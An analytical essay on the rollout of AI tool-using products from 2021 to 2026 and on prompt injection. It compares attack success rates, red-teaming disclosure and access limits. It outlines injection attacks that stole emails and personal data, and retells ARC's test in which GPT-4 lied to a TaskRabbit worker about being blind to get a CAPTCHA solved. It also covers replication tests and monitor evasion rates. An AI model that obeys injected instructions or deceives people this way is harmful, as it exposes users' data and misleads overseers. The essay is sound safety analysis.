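| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | The paper by Greshake and colleagues | OpenAI said its red-teamers had carried out prompt injections |
| Function calling, June 2023 | The theft of an email through plugins | OpenAI warned developers about untrusted tool output |
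| Bard Extensions, September 2023 | Google's own report on prompt attacks | Google's announcement did not mention them |
| Computer use, October 2024 | Data leaks in ChatGPT and Bard | Anthropic warned about instructions in screenshots |

The evidence about Microsoft is the weakest, because no document shows whether Bing Chat's designers realized before the launch that a web page could carry a prompt injection attack. They knew that Bing Chat would put web pages into the same input as their own instructions, and the attack on GPT-3 had been public for five months, so they could easily have inferred it.

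OpenAI was open about the problem in 2023 but sometimes gave it little prominence later. In October 2025, it released Atlas, a web browser with built-in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to a system card from July. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then discussed prompt injection by name in a long Twitter post that gave more detail than Willison had seen before. That December, OpenAI admitted that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

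### Was a warning enough?

A defender of the early launches could argue that OpenAI had disclosed the risk and that it was small at the time. Rehberger himself wrote in May 2023 that most demonstrations had been "mostly amusing and harmless", such as making Bing Chat talk like a pirate. Bing Chat could not send email or buy anything, and OpenAI's own browser could not submit forms. Recorded attacks were still fairly rare in OWASP's incident data for 2026.

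This is a reasonable defence of a chatbot that only searches and answers. It is much weaker for third-party plugins, since Rehberger showed how to steal an email two months after they launched. A low number of recorded incidents is also limited evidence, because someone whose data leaks in the background may never find out.

Warnings were also of little use to people who could not act on them. OpenAI recommended keeping a human in the loop, but Rehberger objected that people had "little to no control" once they started using plugins. They could not see hidden text on a page, and ChatGPT loaded images without asking them. Greshake and colleagues worried that people might trust a search engine's answer more than a phishing email and so be less likely to notice a scam. Zapier could add a confirmation step when it learned of the problem, but an ordinary user could only switch the plugin off.

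This objection is convincing for consumer products but less so for function calling. A developer who read OpenAI's warning could add a confirmation step or leave out the riskiest functions, although the developer's customers might never see the warning.

Some would reply that developers had to release the tools to learn how to defend them. The email demonstration is good evidence for this, because it depended on how two plugins from different companies worked together, which OpenAI might not have tested. However, Greshake and colleagues had found the general danger with mock assistants, and release helps only if the company acts on what it learns. OpenAI learned of the image leak within three weeks of launching plugins but did not start fixing it until December.

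### How much the defences improved

Anthropic's Chrome extension is better evidence for learning after release. When the company announced a preview in August 2025, it reported that in a mode where Claude acted without asking for approval, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic did not recommend that mode, and by default Claude asked before risky actions such as publishing or buying something.

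Three months later, Anthropic tested the extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards, and 1.4% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 4.5 with better safeguards. Anthropic then offered the extension to everyone on its Max plan, while warning that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

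As with the computer use beta, it is hard to say how much the public preview contributed. Anthropic credited training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and its own red-teamers.

By 2026, Anthropic was publishing results for several kinds of task, with and without safeguards such as probes and auto mode.

| Model and task | Successful attempts without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
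| Claude Opus 5, browsing (July) | 3.7% | 0% with auto mode |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browsing (September) | 2.6% | 0% with auto mode |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker (September) | 90.9% | 18.2% with probes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker (September) | 56.9% | 12.8% with probes |

After the July result, a headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers, which looks premature given the September results. In the browser test, Anthropic used attacks that red-teamers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode, so their zero success rate is weak evidence of how the current product would hold up against an attacker who studies it.

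In the coding tests, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 depended heavily on the attacker. An automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 2.7% of attempts across 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically generous to the attacker, which had practised on those exact scenarios and had 200 attempts at each.

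A filter meant to prevent one kind of misuse can also expose users to another risk. Fable 5.1 has a filter that passes some requests about hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly resulted in one. Anthropic said it was working on the problem.

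Other companies' models generally did worse. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark it created with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. In the results Anthropic published that September, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 in all of its prompt injection tests.

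### Why a low attack rate can still be dangerous

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 1.4% rate from November 2025, a single attempt would probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%.

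Repeated attacks are often not independent. After one attempt fails, the next is less likely to succeed, because a model that resists an attack in one situation will probably resist a similar attack there too. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in an earlier edition of the Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the chance of success within 15 attempts would be 38%, but the measured figure was 20%.

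The risk still grew more than sixfold. VentureBeat describes a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test of desktop control. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% after 24. Even with safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

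An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, because p would rise. But repeated attempts also give a company more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool requests because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining a method.

A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. Fable 5.1 in auto mode resisted all 1,100 attempts in the browser test, ten in each of 110 scenarios. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the ten attempts in a scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 110 observations, and the upper limit would be about 2.7%.

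Attackers can also try one message on many people. Suppose a malicious email has a 1% chance of succeeding against each of 1,000 assistants that read it. On average, ten attacks will succeed, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the actual number could vary widely, since many of those assistants may run the same model with the same safeguards. The email might fail against nearly all of them or work against hundreds.

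## How much of the safety testing was made public?

The attack rates that Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 gave outsiders some way to judge its defences. Developers included very little such data in their launch documents from 2021 to 2024. The table compares those documents on six points, counting only what each developer published about the safety of the tool itself.

| Launch | Risk named | Testers identified | Method described | Results as numbers | Changes made because of tests | Remaining risk stated |
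|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bing Chat | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| ChatGPT plugins | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Code Interpreter | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Function calling | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bard Extensions | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Computer use | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

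No developer gave a numerical result from a safety test of its tool. Nakano and colleagues published many figures for WebGPT, as did Anthropic for computer use, but these measured the quality of answers or the number of tasks completed. Microsoft explained how it calculated Bing Chat's success at avoiding harmful content, but gave no scores.

The other columns involve more judgement:

- Risk named: Microsoft and Google get "partly" because they discussed dangers such as false answers or loss of privacy, but not hidden instructions in the pages and emails their assistants read. The WebGPT paper left these out too, but in 2021 the attack did not yet have a name.
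- Testers identified: Microsoft mentioned its own experts and OpenAI's, and OpenAI mentioned "external collaborators" for plugins. Anthropic named three outside organisations that had tested its model, but not whether they had tested computer use.
- Method described: Microsoft set out its simulated conversations step by step. OpenAI and Anthropic reported what their red-teamers had found, but little about how they had worked.
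- Changes made: All three companies described safeguards alongside their red-teaming, but rarely matched a particular finding to a particular change. Bing Chat's cap on turns doesn't count, because Microsoft introduced it after problems in public use.
- Remaining risk: OpenAI acknowledged that risks remained with its read-only browser, but was less clear about other companies' plugins. For Code Interpreter it mentioned only the lost functionality. Google gave Bard users a button for checking answers, which at least implied that some would be wrong.

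Two rows of the table may be slightly inaccurate. Microsoft last revised its document two months after launching Bing Chat, so it may include material that users couldn't read in February. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in the same post as plugins, and the red-teaming described there may have covered both.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI published a much fuller account of its testing in March 2023, shortly before it launched plugins. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card that compares an early version of the model, with few safeguards, to the version OpenAI released. More than 50 outside experts helped with the testing, and the card names 41 testers. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts introduced biases, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many had academic or industry backgrounds.

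The card reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. When tested on continuing snippets of text from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI also published a prediction that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce the risk of a race between AI developers. The prediction came from skilled forecasters, whom OpenAI had asked how the launch might affect competition because it worried that a race would lower safety standards. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it went ahead with the release.

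*What happened when WMD experts tried...* (Gaulkin, 2023) quotes John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI systems. Burden found it "quite novel" for a system card to be so extensive. He was not simply a supporter of OpenAI, since he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models.

A long list of testers doesn't necessarily mean each one tested the model thoroughly. Lauren Kahn, who examined whether GPT-4 could increase the risk of conflict between countries, told Gaulkin she spent about ten hours testing it directly. She considered the testing worthwhile, but mainly as an exploratory exercise.

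The figures in the card were about what GPT-4 wrote. OpenAI described its two main tests with tools only in words.

### GPT-4 with chemistry tools

In one of these tests, a red-teamer connected an early version of GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers, looking up molecules, proposing changes to a compound and checking whether a supplier sold it. The task was to find a compound similar to a leukaemia drug, modify it so that no patent covered it, and buy the result.

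The model worked in the same loop as later tool-using models. When it gave one tool a compound's name instead of its chemical notation, the tool returned an error, and the model looked up the notation. The red-teamer combined the tools to find alternative compounds that were available to buy.

OpenAI chose a harmless drug for the example but warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The red-teamer also ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package still arrived at the red-teamer's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised a university researcher or made a mistake.

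This is useful evidence that tools could give GPT-4 abilities it lacked on its own, but weak evidence of how reliably the model could do such things. OpenAI described one successful example and warned that it had cherry-picked the examples throughout the system card.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tested whether GPT-4 could set up copies of itself and gather resources without human help.

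ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers imagined this program running on a rented server, with a little money and an account for using a language model. They investigated whether it could earn more money, create further copies and make itself more robust. The individual tasks included:

- running a phishing attack against a particular person
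- setting up an open-source language model on a new server
- making sensible plans, including identifying its own vulnerabilities
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for finding help with small jobs

The best-known example involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve one, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

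The exchange shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone to complete a task, but not that it could carry out the whole plan on its own. The card does not explain how much a researcher helped at each step.

ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication. The caution was necessary because ARC could not fine-tune the model for these tasks and did not have access to the final version. That version could handle longer inputs and was sometimes better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to why the earlier versions had failed.

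When OpenAI released the model, it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge it. Releasing the model may still have been reasonable if the earlier versions had failed by a wide margin, but the card gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so outsiders could not check.

### Did these tests cover plugins?

The system card does not describe any test of ChatGPT with plugins. ARC's program could run code, and the chemistry tools resembled plugins, so OpenAI had evidence about what GPT-4 could do with tools in general. But a safety test of the plugin product would also have needed to include the services run by other companies, the store review and the confirmation steps.

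In its plugin announcement, OpenAI described separate red-teaming done before the launch, but did not say which version of the model the testers used or whether any of them had also worked on the system card. Gaulkin wrote that it was unclear whether any of GPT-4's expert testers had access to plugins. Kahn thought it important to reconsider the risks if the model was "hooked up to other systems".

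The published evidence was least detailed for GPT-4 with plugins, the product that could act on a user's behalf. Readers had numbers for GPT-4 without tools and descriptions of GPT-4 with experimental tools, but only a short list of attacks for GPT-4 with plugins.

### What a missing result shows

A developer may have run a test without publishing the result. Google had an AI red team and had written about prompt attacks before it launched Bard Extensions, so it may well have tested them, although it did not mention this in the announcement. A company might also leave out results because lawyers object, or because a product announcement is meant for ordinary users. Either way, readers had no published evidence with which to check the company's judgement.

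Some secrecy also protects users. Sarah Shoker, who worked on the weapons testing for the GPT-4 system card, said "the goal was to balance informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors". OpenAI later withheld details of prompt injection attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid providing "a roadmap for future attackers".

This is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works, but a much weaker reason to withhold the success rate, the number of attempts or the type of tester, since an attacker learns little from these. A company can also publish an attack later, as OpenAI did in 2026 with part of the text of an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported the year before. The attack told ChatGPT to extract a name and address from the user's emails and submit them to an outside site, and it had worked in 50% of tests that used a particular user request.

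When a company says it red-teamed a product but gives no numbers, readers can't tell how safe the product is. OpenAI's results with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, show why. In a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios, human red-teamers found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases, while GPT-Red found them in 84%. A company that had used only the human testers could have truthfully reported that most of their attempts failed, even though it had missed most of the weaknesses.

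Burden also told Gaulkin that internal testing can put pressure on organisations to "shove things under the rug". Publishing a figure gives outsiders a specific claim to question, though it doesn't remove this pressure, because the company still chooses what to measure.

### What changed with Operator

By January 2025, OpenAI was publishing much more about its tool-using products. Its system card for Operator covers all six points in the table. OpenAI listed 48 individual red-teamers and two organisations, and said that its own staff had first tested the model with no safeguards. The outside testers then tried to get around the safeguards OpenAI had added as a result. They used mock websites and emails to avoid causing real harm, and OpenAI warned that their findings might not capture the worst cases.

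The 13 mistakes in 100 everyday tasks and the 23% injection rate come from this card. OpenAI also reported that when its staff reviewed the injection attacks that still worked on the final model, they found only one truly concerning case, which a separate monitor caught.

That monitor detected 76 of 77 attacks that red-teamers had created, and it wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI reported that one red-teaming session led it to raise the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

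Outsiders can also use published figures to work out what the company did not report. The monitor's false alarm rate was about 0.34%, so if one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, it would raise about 34 false alarms for every real attack. Users might then get used to dismissing its warnings, even though it missed very few attacks in tests.

Operator's card also included a test of autonomous replication, this time with success rates. OpenAI ran each task ten times, with up to 400 steps per attempt. The model registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed instructions. It ran GPT-2, a small and much older language model, in 30% of attempts, but never ran the larger Mistral 7B. It failed partly because it often misread long strings of characters on the screen. Unlike ARC's result, these figures show where the model failed, but OpenAI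 ran this test itself.

### Publishing results that got worse

In July 2025, the system card for ChatGPT agent compared the agent with two versions of Operator. For this comparison, OpenAI tested only the models, without other safeguards such as monitors. Higher figures are better.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
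| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting attacks that require it to fetch private data first | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator in four of these five tests. OpenAI published the results anyway and wrote that a successful attack could do more damage than before because the agent had access to more tools at once. This was more informative than the 2023 plugin announcement, which gave no such figures.

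However, the table in the card does not give the number of scenarios in the data theft tests. A drop from 75% to 67% could easily be chance with 100 scenarios, but almost certainly not with 1,000. OpenAI did give the number of tasks in a test of whether the agent would mistakenly share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. But eight tasks are so few that an agent that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

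### Two sets of results in August 2026

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI added prompt injection results to its system card for the GPT-5.6 family of models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. Agents mainly face indirect attacks, so averaging the two rates could have hidden the weakness that matters most to agents' users.

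OpenAI also showed what a successful attack could do in practice by letting GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions of the models, followed on 6 August. It gives Sol a perfect score against known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. This result is compatible with the earlier one because OpenAI tested a different version of the model against different attacks. But older models had already scored 99.8% or 100% on the same test, so the test could hardly show further improvement. OpenAI also mentioned stronger attacks on search and function calling but gave no separate scores for them.

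### What is still hard to check

A product's safety remains difficult to track from one document to the next. In 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator's confirmation rate had risen from 92% to 94% with o3. Two months later, the ChatGPT agent card gave 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two versions, and the table did not explain the difference. In August 2026, OpenAI warned readers that they should generally not compare scores with those in earlier system cards, because its tests and grading methods change. Updating the tests is sensible, since attackers also improve, but it makes a decline in safety harder for outsiders to notice.

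OpenAI has also become less specific about some of its testers. It named the people who red-teamed Operator, but the red-teaming section of the ChatGPT agent card describes those who tested for prompt injection only as "several organizations" specialising in cybersecurity. Readers could not look up their experience or ask what they had found.

Most of the figures still come from developers' own tests, and outside reviewers often have to rely on those figures. The entry for *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, cites OpenAI's system card as its source for the product's training against prompt injection. OpenAI withheld the red-teamers' attacks, so the index's compilers could not have repeated those tests.

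## How quickly were waitlists, caps and previews lifted?

The companies published few test results, but outsiders could at least see how quickly each one expanded access. A slow rollout makes a product safer only if the company uses the time to find and fix problems.

Most of the waitlists ended within four months. In the table, the ChatGPT dates up to January 2024 come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and the Claude dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Microsoft announced its changes to Bing Chat in blog posts and on Twitter. An alpha is an early trial version and a beta is a later one, but companies use both words loosely.

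| Product | Date | Change in access | Days since previous stage | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 Feb 2023 | Preview with a waitlist, no cap on turns | – | 0 |
| | 17 Feb | 5 turns per session, 50 per day | 10 | 10 |
| | About 21 Feb | 6 and 60 | 4 | 14 |
| | 24 Feb | 6 and 100 | 3 | 17 |
| | 4 Mar | 8 and 100 | 8 | 25 |
| | 7 Mar | 8 and 120 | 3 | 28 |
| | 8 Mar | 10 and 120 | 1 | 29 |
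| | 14 Mar | 15 and 150 | 6 | 35 |
| | 25 Mar | 20 and 200 | 11 | 46 |
| | 4 May | Waitlist ends | 40 | 86 |
| | 1 June | 30 and 300 | 28 | 114 |
| ChatGPT browsing | 23 Mar 2023 | Alpha with a waitlist | – | 0 |
| | 12 May | Beta for all Plus subscribers | 50 | 50 |
| | 3 July | Suspended | 52 | 102 |
| | 27 Sept | Restored for Plus subscribers | 86 | 188 |
| | 17 Oct | Out of beta | 20 | 208 |
| Code Interpreter | 23 Mar 2023 | Alpha with a waitlist | – | 0 |
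| | 6 July | Beta for all Plus subscribers | 105 | 105 |
| Third-party plugins | 23 Mar 2023 | Alpha with a waitlist | – | 0 |
| | 12 May | Beta for all Plus subscribers | 50 | 50 |
| | 19 Mar 2024 | No new conversations | 312 | 362 |
| | 9 Apr 2024 | Existing conversations end | 21 | 383 |
| Function calling | 13 June 2023 | Open to API developers, but GPT-4 has a waitlist | – | 0 |
| | 6 July | GPT-4 opens to existing paying developers | 23 | 23 |
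| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 16 Mar 2023 | 20 customers | – | 0 |
| | 18 July | 600 customers | 124 | 124 |
| Bard Extensions | 19 Sept 2023 | Open in English | – | 0 |
| Claude tool use | 4 Apr 2024 | Public beta | – | 0 |
| | 30 May | Out of beta | 56 | 56 |
| Claude computer use | 22 Oct 2024 | Public beta | – | 0 |
| | 19 Aug 2026 | Out of beta | 666 | 666 |

### Raising Bing Chat's cap

Microsoft opened its Bing Chat preview on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). There was no cap on turns at first, according to Endicott's (2023) *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Ten days later, Microsoft limited turns per session and per day because long sessions confused the model. Over the next 104 days, it raised both limits sixfold.

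Microsoft first raised Bing's chat limits within a week, after users asked for longer chats. In *The new Bing and Edge*, it estimated that six turns per session and 60 per day would be enough for most people's normal daily use, but it already planned to allow 100 per day.

According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, Microsoft also added a tagging system to help Bing Chat distinguish between its own answers, search results and users' questions, which it sometimes mixed up. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports that Parakhin called the tags a prerequisite for a new version of the chatbot's instructions, which Microsoft needed before it could allow more turns. Eight days later, the session cap rose from six to eight. This is the clearest case of Microsoft fixing a problem before raising the cap, but the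 company published no measurements of how well the fix worked.

Microsoft explained the later increases only briefly:

- 7 March, 120 per day: Parakhin wrote that the service "seems to be holding up fine", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023). He could have meant either the chatbot's behaviour or the servers.
- 8 March, 10 per session: Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, credited "steady progress with quality of experience", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023).
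- 14 March, 15 and 150: Mehdi announced the new limits without giving a reason. The date comes from Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*.
- 25 March, 20 and 200: Microsoft tried these limits over a weekend "to see how things go". It kept them after the trial appeared to go well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).
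- 1 June, 30 and 300: Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* give no reason. Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, quotes a Microsoft vice president, Jordi Ribas, who simply called the change "good news".

Microsoft had originally attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. By 14 March, 25 days after introducing the cap, it again allowed sessions of that length, and 11 days later it allowed longer ones. From June, users could resume old conversations that had reached the previous limit. Relaxing the limits was reasonable if the tags and new instructions had solved the problem, but the only evidence outsiders had for that was Microsoft's own statement.

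The daily cap probably had a different purpose, since someone who starts a new topic every five turns never has a long session, however many turns they use in a day. In a 4 March tweet quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), Parakhin wrote that people would only use up their 100 daily turns if they were "scraping or something". A daily cap helps limit scraping (automated data collection) and server overload.

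Microsoft loosened the chatbot's behaviour during the same weeks. In early March, it reported changing behaviours that had unnecessarily constrained the chatbot's replies or made it seem defensive. It also added a counter showing users how many turns they had left.

### The end of Bing's waitlist

Microsoft dropped the waitlist on 4 May, 86 days after the launch. It attributed the decision to customers' adoption, engagement and feedback, and reported more than half a billion chats in 90 days. Microsoft also said it had added safeguards against harmful content based on what it saw in the preview, but gave no figures for how well they worked.

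The limited preview handled half a billion chats in 90 days, or about 5.6 million a day. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in a million chats would happen five or six times a day. The preview was therefore large enough to reveal quite rare problems, but its size also meant that the public was exposed to them. Digital Trends reported that more than a million people had joined the waitlist in its first 48 hours.

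In the same announcement, Microsoft said it would soon let outside companies build plugins for Bing Chat, such as one for booking restaurants through OpenTable. The company was admitting more users while preparing to let the chatbot do more, so its experience with a version that could only search and write would be less useful as evidence about the next one.

### Opening and suspending ChatGPT's tools

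When OpenAI launched plugins, it promised to widen access "as we learn more". Fifty days later, it began giving all Plus subscribers the browser and third-party plugins. In the release note, OpenAI warned that experimental features might change, but did not report what it had learned from the alpha. Rehberger had told the company about the image leak 33 days before the rollout began, and the leak was still unfixed. A week after plugins opened to all subscribers, Willison wrote about how Rehberger had used them to steal an email.

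Code Interpreter took 105 days to reach all Plus subscribers, longer than third-party plugins. Risk is unlikely to explain the difference, because Code Interpreter's sandbox was supposed to have no internet access, while some plugins could send emails or place orders. Running a sandbox for every user may have required more computing capacity, but OpenAI did not give a reason. A brief interruption on 14 July seems to have been an ordinary outage, since Search Engine Journal (2023) reported that OpenAI's status page listed it as maintenance.

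The browser is the clearest case of OpenAI withdrawing a tool. OpenAI switched it off on 3 July, 52 days after opening it to all Plus subscribers, because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page when a user asked for it. Digital Trends (2023), which described the problem as a paywall flaw, quotes OpenAI as saying it wanted to "do right by content owners". OpenAI added that this was "why we started with a beta".

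OpenAI restored browsing 86 days later and did not explain the fix in its release note. After another 20 days, it took browsing out of beta, and subscribers no longer had to turn it on in their settings.

OpenAI could evidently withdraw a tool quickly when it thought a problem was serious enough. Its release notes list no similar suspension of third-party plugins after the email demonstration, which involved users' private data rather than publishers' articles.

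### Why OpenAI closed plugins

Third-party plugins never left beta. OpenAI introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023, with actions that did much the same job as plugins. It planned to open a store for GPTs that month but did not open it until 10 January 2024.

*Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the closing dates from the company's help page. Users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, and existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April. All Plus subscribers had been able to use plugins for about ten months.

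Demand for plugins had been weak from early on. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023) summarised a meeting at which Altman told developers that plugins other than browsing did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. Altman thought many companies believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. OpenAI later asked for the article to be taken down, but Willison had a similar experience, using browsing and Code Interpreter every day without finding a third-party plugin worth keeping. He also quoted Matt Rickard's observation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website.

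Altman's comment also helps explain why function calling, which let companies put OpenAI's models inside their own products, lasted longer than plugins. OpenAI had planned to bring plugins to its API after the alpha, but according to Habib, Altman no longer expected that to happen soon.

In its closure notice, OpenAI said it was ending the plugin beta because of the adoption of GPTs. It counted hundreds of thousands of GPTs and a little over 1,000 plugins. These numbers overstate the difference in demand for tools, because people could make a GPT without writing code or connecting it to any outside service.

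Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen in November and emailed plugin developers just before Christmas to suggest they build GPTs instead. Several developers thought plugins were better than GPTs.

Gizmodo suggested that security concerns might also have contributed to the closure of plugins, because researchers had shown that plugins could expose chat histories and personal information. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and it kept the riskiest part of plugins by letting GPTs send requests to outside services. ChatGPT had a built-in confirmation step for actions, so the change probably made users somewhat safer, but there is little evidence that OpenAI closed plugins for that reason.

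### Products with no waitlist for the tool itself

API developers could use function calling with GPT-3.5 on the day OpenAI announced the feature, but had to get through a waitlist to use GPT-4. OpenAI said it intended to remove that waitlist. On 6 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023), it gave GPT-4 access to existing developers who had made successful payments. This was 114 days after it announced the model. It planned to admit new developers by the end of July.

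OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* mentions demand from millions of developers and says further increases in usage limits would depend on available computing power. It also claims that the chat format helps lower the risk of prompt injection by separating users' content from instructions. OpenAI gave no figures for this, and the announcement does not discuss instructions hidden in a tool's output, which OpenAI had warned developers about in June.

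Microsoft expanded its test of 365 Copilot from 20 business customers to 600 in 124 days. The number of customers is a poor guide to how many people could use it, because one customer might have a handful of testers and another several thousand.

Google previewed Bard Extensions in May 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Bard Extensions let Google access your Gmail and Docs* (2023), and released them about four months later. They worked only in English (Fortune, 2023), which was purely a limit on access.

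Anthropic started a public beta of Claude's tool use in early April 2024. In *Tool use (function calling)*, Anthropic asks developers to add a beta label dated 4 April to their requests, and The Decoder (2024) reported on the feature the next day. The beta lasted 56 days, compared with 666 days for computer use, although Anthropic opened both features to API developers on the first day of their betas.

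### What the intervals can show

Ranking companies by the length of their previews would be misleading because some previews restricted access more than others. Anthropic's computer use stayed in beta almost 12 times as long as its tool use, but developers could start using either without joining a waitlist. When these features left beta, developers mainly just no longer had to add the beta label. Ending Bing's waitlist, by contrast, let in people who had no access before.

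The sample is also too small for a useful average. The table covers nine products or features from four companies, and three of the nine launched together as ChatGPT plugins. A difference of a few weeks could be due to a holiday, a delayed software release or a shortage of chips.

Habib reported that a shortage of GPUs, the processors that run large models, was delaying many of OpenAI's plans. OpenAI could not give more people the version of GPT-4 that accepted longer inputs, and a wider release of image input had to wait for more GPUs. When GPT-4 launched, OpenAI said it would adjust subscribers' usage cap according to demand. Some limits that look like safety measures may therefore have been ways to ration scarce computing power.

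Commercial pressure is harder to identify from dates. Microsoft celebrated Bing's growing share of the search market in the same post that ended the waitlist, so it clearly cared about growth, but it would also have wanted to expand a safe product. A short preview might also mean that the company learned quickly. Microsoft's changes to Bing Chat's tags and instructions are some evidence of that. OpenAI, however, opened plugins to all subscribers while a reported leak remained unfixed.

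These decisions would be easier to judge if companies had published safety results when they relaxed a limit. Microsoft's announcements about Bing contained at most usage data, and OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT mostly described the new access. Anthropic's *Claude can now use tools*, which announced the end of the tool-use beta, included customer stories but no safety test. In one of the stories, a tutoring company reported 42% more positive feedback.

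The best example of published evidence came later, from Anthropic's Chrome extension. When Anthropic widened access in November 2025, it reported that 1.4% of attacks still succeeded, so readers could judge whether that was low enough.

The evidence for taking computer use out of beta was less complete. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* emphasises speed and cost, and gives the example of a customer whose longest insurance workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13. It doesn't cite the prompt injection results that Anthropic had published 26 days earlier. Those results were encouraging for Claude Opus 5 but much less so for Claude Opus 4.8, which also worked with the new version of the tool.

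## Does learning from real use justify early release?

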